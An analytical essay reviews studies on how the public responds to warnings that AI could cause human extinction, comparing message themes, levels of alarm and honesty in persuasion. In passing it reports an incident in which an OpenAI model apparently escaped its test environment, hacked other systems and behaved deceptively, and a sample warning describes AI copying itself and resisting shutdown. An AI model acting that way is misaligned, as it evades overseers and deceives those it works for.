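Some studies had no control group. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys by Alexia Georgiadis. She worked for the Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of existential risks. In each survey, she asked 50 Americans or Dutch people about the causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video, and asked again. The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning and a 500-word case from the news site Vox for worrying about AI.

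People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Georgiadis also asked people to list and rank events that could cause extinction, and counted their awareness as higher if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in 26 to 64 percent of people, depending on the item.

The ranking measure is biased upwards because it counts every upward move as an effect and every downward move as no change. People who answered carelessly both times would therefore still produce some apparent gains. The average estimate avoids this bias because falls offset rises, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much it would have changed anyway. A follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, added more media items and a 0-to-10 rating of concern, also taken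 before and after exposure.

Informal polls suggest that people's answers about AI risk drift a good deal. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the research group AI Impacts asked people how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, showed them one argument for worrying, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average rose by only about 1.3 points.

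One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it third most compelling. A reader who calls a warning compelling may therefore just mean that it is well put.

In the first, much smaller poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A case for worrying about extinction can therefore leave people less worried, but the likely cause here was the counterarguments rather than too much fear. Janis and Feshbach, and later Chu, found that milder appeals held up better against a contrary message. It would be useful to know whether this is also true of extinction warnings, which usually draw counterarguments.

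The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the results suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent. Half of the people polled had initially put it at 11 percent or more, so the lower estimate may have reassured many of them.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35, and then the audience asked questions.

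*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

That rise makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each band. When the median is near the edge of a band, a few people changing bands can move it by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people chose the same band both times. The change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject.

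| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the 15 people with only a little familiarity became less worried, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to be blunt with newcomers. But even if one newcomer in ten reacted against such talks, a group that small could quite easily contain none of them. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to establish anything about experts.

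These newcomers were also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about the risk of human extinction, and before it began, 93 percent of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because the talk annoyed them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after a talk arguing for it. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and so had a stake in the talk appearing to work.

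The audience heard counterarguments, as people in the first AI Impacts poll had, but became more worried rather than less, possibly because Soares was there to reply. This is only a guess, since the two audiences were so different, but it would be easy to test by adding a reply under each counterargument in a poll.

### Extinction in last place

Campaigners and consultants have mostly asked which of AI's dangers a message should be about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied this question with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. The research team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

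The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores high if people often pick it as most compelling and seldom as least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, a less uniform result than the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics".

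A MaxDiff score is relative because each person chooses one message over others, so some theme has to come last even if all of them persuade. Suppose messages on three of the themes changed the share of people who signed a petition by the following percentage points, compared with no message.

| Theme | If every message helps | If the extinction message backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +10 | +10 |
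| Children | +9 | +9 |
| Extinction | +6 | −6 |

A ranking of themes can't distinguish a weak theme from one that does harm, because the order would be the same in either case. Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence that a campaigner with room for one message should choose one about jobs, but none that an extinction warning would leave people less willing to act than no message at all. Their study also relied on participants' own judgments of which messages would motivate them, and people don't always judge this correctly.

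Ranking topics does not test levels of fear either. A message about jobs may be less frightening than one about extinction, but it is also more familiar and easier to believe. If the flu clinic asked students whether they would rather read about flu or exam stress, it still would not know whether to mention the nineteen-year-old's death. To test fear, researchers have to keep the danger the same and vary how alarming the description is.

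Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one message can also distort a theme's score. The mental health theme scored badly largely because people disliked one message, in which the speaker says that AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was zero, the middle of the scale. Trippenbach and colleagues maintain that the theme mattered more than the wording, but a different set of extinction messages might have scored higher.

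### Whether people turn away from death

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of extinction warnings partly to people's reluctance to think about death. Drawing on terror management theory, they argue that people reminded of death cling to their existing worldview and so play down or reject the message. In their view, a warning as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch people's attention, but most would then dismiss it. They suggest that members of the AI safety community underestimate this reaction because they themselves are unusually able to stay effective when they hear about mortal danger.

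They also give two explanations unrelated to death. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. People also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The ranking can't distinguish between the three explanations, since extinction would do badly under all of them.

Other evidence in the same paper suggests that the explanation about death is the weakest. In focus groups on the children theme, people kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about such deaths appeared in August 2025. These stories drew people in even though they were about death. A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own.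 But messages about weapons of mass destruction also scored higher than those about extinction, although such weapons could kill the reader too.

Trippenbach and colleagues also regard *The Day After* as a success. They think it worked because people in 1983 had learned about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may well be right, but it implies that a vivid reminder of mass death can work when people find the danger familiar. In the pooled experiments on other topics, messages that mentioned death still persuaded on average, though at first they persuaded less than other messages did.

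Their remaining argument is that three years of prominent extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement. Without a comparison to a world where nobody issued the warnings, this can't show that they were too frightening, or even that they failed. Awareness of the risk has certainly grown. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of Americans aware of it rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 15 percent in April 2024 and then to 24 percent. A later update, the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to incidents of AI systems going rogue. The method is rough, and a trend can't separate the effect of warnings from that of events.

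Concern about extinction has not made AI a political priority, however. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as an important issue. That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and gave AI priority, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among voters who did not expect extinction, about one in eighteen gave AI priority, which is nearly the same. (Rounding makes both fractions approximate.)

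Persuading people that AI might kill everyone may do little by itself to change what they want from politicians. Defensive avoidance might explain this, but some voters may think nothing can be done, or may give pollsters answers they don't take very seriously.

### From conjecture to a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the consultancy ran in July and August 2026. Focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women listened to messages about AI and recorded their reactions with dials. In the first round, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

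For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, warnings of catastrophic risk no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

The second script was probably more frightening as well as more believable, and there is no sign that the extra fear put people off. But Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious reports no sample sizes or scores, and focus groups are usually too small to measure a difference reliably.

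The first round did match the AI Impacts polls in one respect, since appeals to authority did poorly in both. Higbee worried that terrible outcomes seem unlikely to people, which would explain why a real incident helped. It gave them more reason to think the danger was possible than an executive's opinion or a more graphic ending could.

People in the first round supported six policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, a campaign for those policies may not need to frighten people about extinction. In the second round, some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A more frightening message would not have resolved her doubt, which was about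 response efficacy.

### Three levels of alarm

No published experiment appears to have compared three or more levels of alarm in an extinction warning, so the threshold remains untested for AI. The Oxford dissertation used three articles that differed in how much hope they offered, not in how badly AI might turn out. The Zurich headlines differed in subject. The other studies tested either one level of alarm or several messages that differed in too many ways to rank by alarm.

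The closest thing to a graded test concerns jobs. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a forecast that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for policies such as a universal basic income or limits on automation.

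UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that, of three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible. This does not establish that the forecasts had different effects, so it does not show that the most alarming date persuaded least. Menon and Zhang also varied when the danger would arrive, not its severity, and losing a job, even in 2026, is far less severe than extinction.

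Extinction is already as severe as an outcome can be, so researchers who wanted to vary fear in a warning about it could not make the outcome worse, but they could vary how vividly they describe it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's honours project, in which Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people a story about one of several AI risks, such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots, told either through a single victim or through statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the stories with a victim raised it more, apparently because people found them more vivid. The most compelling story described an imaginary victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed.

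In a test of AI extinction warnings, a mild version might state the risk in one sentence, a moderate version might explain how AI could escape human control, and a strong version might follow one family through the last days before extinction. All three would need the same evidence, risk estimate and recommendation. A fourth group would read nothing. The researchers would also have to measure fear, because the strong version might not frighten readers.

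Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the moderate and strong versions. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 for their three experiments.

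## The argument over how dire AI extinction warnings should be

Campaigners have had to choose their wording without such an experiment. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini complains that Coxon gave no proof and didn't tell the public what to do. He could have done both without making the danger sound smaller, so a dispute over whether his warning was too dire has to start by defining "dire".

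### What a writer can turn up or down

A warning can be dire in at least six ways, and a writer can change most of them separately.

| Element | Milder | More dire |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the outcome is | Many people lose their jobs | Everyone dies |
| How likely it is | One in a hundred | Nine in ten |
| How soon it could come | This century | By 2030 |
| How vividly the writer describes it | A percentage | A family's last days |
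| How certain the speaker sounds | "I may be wrong" | "There is no doubt" |
| Whether there is a way out | A treaty could prevent it | Nothing can stop it |

An extinction warning is already at the dire end of the first row, so the real choices are in the other five rows. Coxon named a near date but gave no probability and described no scenario. He appealed mainly to other AI researchers, urging them to think about what they were building. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon's claim and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

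The likelihood of an event is easy to confuse with certainty about that likelihood. A roulette player can be certain that the odds are long, and a forecaster can guess 50 percent while admitting to being very unsure. It also matters whether a probability is conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a claim about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of anyone building it in the next ten years, and a 95 percent chance that it would then kill everyone, should put the chance of extinction from superintelligence built in that decade at 38 percent.

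The survey at Soares's Harvard talk asked about unimpeded development. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this condition may have raised the answers relative to a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 percent.

A warning can be made more vivid without changing the probability it states. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most people have been on a plane, so the risk is easier to picture. The comparison also introduces a choice that people don't have with AI, because a passenger can refuse to fly.

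### Saying it plainly

Nate Soares argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone should say so, even to politicians. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and take the belief less seriously. He recalls a dinner at which the boldest warning anyone gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that they were worried superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

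*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, gives four reasons to talk about extinction rather than deepfakes or bioterrorism. Audiences can tell when an argument isn't the speaker's real one. Officials are more willing to discuss superintelligence than campaigners assume. Laws against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. There may also be too little time to start with familiar problems and persuade people gradually.

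Soares recognises that some of the evidence for this is ambiguous. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken SB 1047 for ordinary industry regulation, because people who expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports.

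Experimenters could test that last point by attaching the same extinction warning to a request for either annual reports or an international halt, then asking readers how seriously the writer takes the danger. If Soares is right, the modest request should make the warning less believable.

His strongest evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and there was no milder book for comparison. Someone can also endorse the book without accepting its warning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified statement, thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration but doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction.

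Soares suggests answering sceptics by pointing to the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who see a real danger, but appeals to authority were weak in both the AI Impacts polls and the first round of dial tests. Sceptics also have authorities to cite. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

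Soares draws mostly on meetings with officials and other prominent people, while researchers who favour talking about nearer harms have mostly tested the general public. Each side could be right about its own audience. A senator who becomes afraid of superintelligence can propose a law, as Bernie Sanders has done by calling for a ban, but most voters can do much less. Under Witte's model, the same blunt warning should therefore work better on senators than on voters.

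### Starting with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make a political case for talking about jobs and children. Politicians respond to issues that voters rank as important, and when voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and industry settle it among themselves. If concern about jobs made AI a voting issue, the resulting pressure could produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

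Their evidence that people prefer messages about jobs is good, but it is less clear that these messages would create political pressure. In their own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

People can also be wrong about what will move them. The London School of Economics reports a climate study in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages. When the researchers tried different messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. This is a reason to distrust rankings based on what people say would motivate them, though responding to an advertisement is a small act, and the study doesn't imply that extinction would motivate people more than jobs would.

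Whether a campaign can warn about nearer harms instead of extinction depends on the policy it wants. Anger about jobs might lead to retraining grants, and anger about children might lead to age limits on chatbots, but neither would slow work on superintelligence. Compulsory testing and incident reports could help with both nearer harms and extinction risk. So the approach of Trippenbach and colleagues suits a campaign for testing much better than one for a halt.

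Engagious recommends raising nearer harms first. Its script begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, then raises the threat to humanity, and ends with specific laws. The idea is that a speaker who is right about familiar problems earns the credibility to raise an unfamiliar one. This is plausible, but Engagious does not report trying the same material in another order, and by its own account the real incident made the difference.

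A script that covers both present harms and extinction would be self-defeating if one crowded out the other. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such experiments cannot settle whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

There is better support for ending with specific laws. For Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, people in Britain listened to five messages about AI policy and rated them moment by moment. The most persuasive messages named who was responsible, what was at stake and what to do. People liked hopeful messages without a concrete plan while listening, but liked them far less when they thought about them afterwards. Campaigners who want to relieve people's fear should therefore offer a plan rather than a cheerful tone.

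Soares and Yudkowsky accept that jobs are a real issue and are fine with mentioning them, but they object to hiding the larger worry. The Engagious script largely avoids this objection because it eventually mentions the threat to humanity, though a listener who leaves halfway through will miss that part.

### If nothing happens for years

Some people who accept that AI could cause extinction still worry about urgent warnings, because AI may take decades to become that dangerous. If the public hears that catastrophe is close, and then sees ten years of useful products and smaller harms, it may stop listening just as the danger becomes acute. They think campaigners should say that nobody knows when the danger will arrive and it may be more than a decade away, but that precautions take a long time to prepare.

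How much credibility a quiet decade should cost depends on what the speaker predicted. Suppose a listener thinks a campaigner and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The campaigner puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at p, and the sceptic puts it at zero. If the ten years pass safely, the probability that the campaigner was right becomes

(1 − p) / (2 − p).

For a campaigner who said 10 percent, this is 47 percent, barely lower than the 50 percent at the start. It is 33 percent for one who said 50 percent, and only 5 percent for one who said 95 percent. Real listeners may be less forgiving and remember only that somebody said everyone would die. Even so, the risk to credibility comes from high probabilities and near dates, and a campaigner could describe the danger vividly without adding to that risk. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book makes a conditional claim,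 so a quiet decade in which nobody built superintelligence would not count against it, provided that people remembered the condition.

So far, concern has risen rather than collapsed. More Americans are aware of the risk than in 2022, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain after a series of warnings. But AI has also improved quickly, and incidents such as the one at Hugging Face have given people new reasons to worry, so nobody knows how persuasive the warnings would remain if little happened for a long time.

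### An objection from someone who thinks the alarm is false

The computer scientist Andrew Ng deeply disagrees that AI may cause human extinction, but says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely believe it. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI.

His example is a large study by a British group he doesn't name. He says extinction messages largely failed in it, while messages about AI in warfare and the environment did better. This sounds like the work of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. In a proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, it planned to test messages about different AI harms and to record actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. Counting signatures would be better than asking people which message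 they prefer, but comparing topics still would not show how dire an extinction warning should be.

Ng adds that his side "beat back" the extinction argument a couple of years ago, but polls suggest that many Americans still believe it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's more recent poll of voters put the figure at 27 percent, so the answer depends heavily on the question. The warnings have been much less effective at getting people to act.

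Testing messages is not dishonest in itself. The flu clinic can test two leaflets and print the better one, as long as both are true. Ng has a stronger case against groups that adopt whichever worry is popular, and he is right to check whether a group's position is consistent. Soares would presumably agree, since he also thinks campaigners should give their real reasons.

Ng compares fear of AI to fear of nuclear power. He blames the fear of nuclear power for millions of deaths from air pollution caused by other energy sources. If he is right about AI, a more persuasive extinction warning would do more damage. Persuasion experiments can't show whether he is right, because they measure what people believe after a warning, not whether the warning is true.

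### Too frightening or too hard to believe

If researchers found that the most dire extinction warning persuaded less than a moderate one, defensive avoidance would be one explanation. Higbee's would also fit, because people might not have believed the warning. The table shows how disbelief could make support for a law peak at a moderate warning even if nobody were too afraid. Its numbers are invented and based on the assumption that a warning raises support only among readers who believe it.

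| Version | Readers who believe it | Rise in support among believers (points) | Average rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| Moderate | 60% | 35 | 21 |
| Strong | 30% | 50 | 15 |

The strong version works best among people who believe it, but it does worst overall because so few do. If better evidence raised the share who believe it from 30 to 60 percent, the average rise would double to 30 points and the downturn would disappear.

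To test whether a strong warning fails because people disbelieve it or because it frightens them too much, researchers can add evidence to it and change nothing else. The evidence should make the warning more persuasive if disbelief was the problem, but less persuasive if excessive fear was, because evidence makes the danger harder to dismiss. Asking people whether they believe the warning is not enough, because frightened people may protect themselves by denying the danger.

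The second round of dial tests came close to this, since a script with a real incident was more persuasive. Other parts of the script had also changed, but the result points towards disbelief. So does the Oxford dissertation, in which the fear article lost credibility but still raised perceived risk the most.

Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. People did not believe many of its claims. Fear is unlikely to be the reason, because the script described benefits, so far-fetched claims can evidently fail even when they are not frightening.

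The two explanations call for different changes to the warning. A campaigner who has frightened people too much should describe the danger less graphically or say more about the remedy. If people don't believe the warning, the campaigner needs evidence and could keep the graphic description. Toning it down may help a little, but it doesn't give people a better reason to believe it.

But disbelief can't be the whole obstacle, because many people already think extinction is likely and have done nothing about it. More evidence will not help them much. They may be asking what to do, as a friend asked Forlini after Coxon's post.

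### One warning at three levels of alarm

In an experiment with three levels of alarm, every version could contain this text, so that the stated probability never changes:

> A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Congress could ban companies from building systems more capable than people until the companies can show how to control them. You can ask your representative to support such a law.

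The mild version has nothing else. The moderate version adds an explanation after the first sentence:

> Such a system could copy itself to other computers, resist attempts to switch it off, and use biological weapons against us.

The strong version includes that explanation and follows it with a scene:

> It might look like this. The hospitals fill on a Tuesday. By Thursday nobody answers the emergency line. Your daughter is lying on the bathroom floor, asking when she will feel better, and you are too ill to stand up.

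Comparing the strong and moderate versions mostly tests the effect of vividness, although the strong version is also longer. The mild and moderate versions differ in how much they explain, so if the moderate one did better, the reason might be the explanation rather than any extra fear.

The scene may also change how likely readers think extinction is. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just pictured the bathroom floor may feel the chance is much higher than one in ten. Yet extinction through a disease that fills the hospitals in a week must be less likely than extinction overall. The words "It might look like this" are meant to stop readers from taking the scene as a forecast, but they may not be enough.

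Researchers could check whether a warning misleads readers by asking them afterwards what probability it gave and what probability they now believe. If readers of the strong version remembered "one in two" when it gave a lower figure, it would have misled them without containing a false sentence.

### How far a speaker may choose the dose

Speakers are tempted to be dishonest in different ways depending on which theory of fear they accept. If more fear always persuades more, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent has a reason to say 50. If persuasion peaks at moderate fear, someone who thinks it is 90 percent has a reason to say 10. If persuasion levels off instead, speakers have less reason to lie, because once people are moderately afraid, neither exaggerating nor understating the risk persuades them more.

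The probability and date in a warning are claims, so a campaigner isn't free to adjust them to make the warning less frightening, whereas a drug company can simply choose a lower dose. A doctor whose patient faces a one-in-ten chance of dying in surgery can speak gently and describe the alternatives, but can't call the chance one in a hundred just because the patient looks anxious. A campaigner can likewise leave out the daughter on the bathroom floor, because that doesn't change what the warning claims. Soares allows for this in a footnote to *A case for courage*, where he says that by cowardice he means the content of what people say rather than their tone, and accepts that apparent arrogance or overconfidence can cause a backlash.

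If the plateau is real, a speaker who believes the danger is extreme can say so without becoming less persuasive, but adding the scene with the daughter would not make the warning more persuasive. The scene would still upset people, so a plateau would favour stating the danger plainly and leaving the scene out. The pooled experiments are too imprecise to establish that a plateau exists, but a campaigner who followed this advice would not lose much if the experiments turned out to be misleading.

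An inverted U would be harder to act on. Nobody knows where the peak would be for an extinction warning, and it might differ between a nervous reader and a calm one. An honest speaker who worried that a warning was past the peak could cut the graphic detail and explain the remedy better. But if the speaker thinks extinction is very likely, even the mildest truthful warning might be past the peak.

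That speaker could say nothing to some audiences without lying, but silence would be more persuasive only if the warning backfired. There is also a reason to warn people apart from persuading them, because they have an interest in knowing that their lives are at risk, whether or not they go on to support a law. And if a senator asks directly for the odds, the speaker has to give the number they believe or decline to answer.
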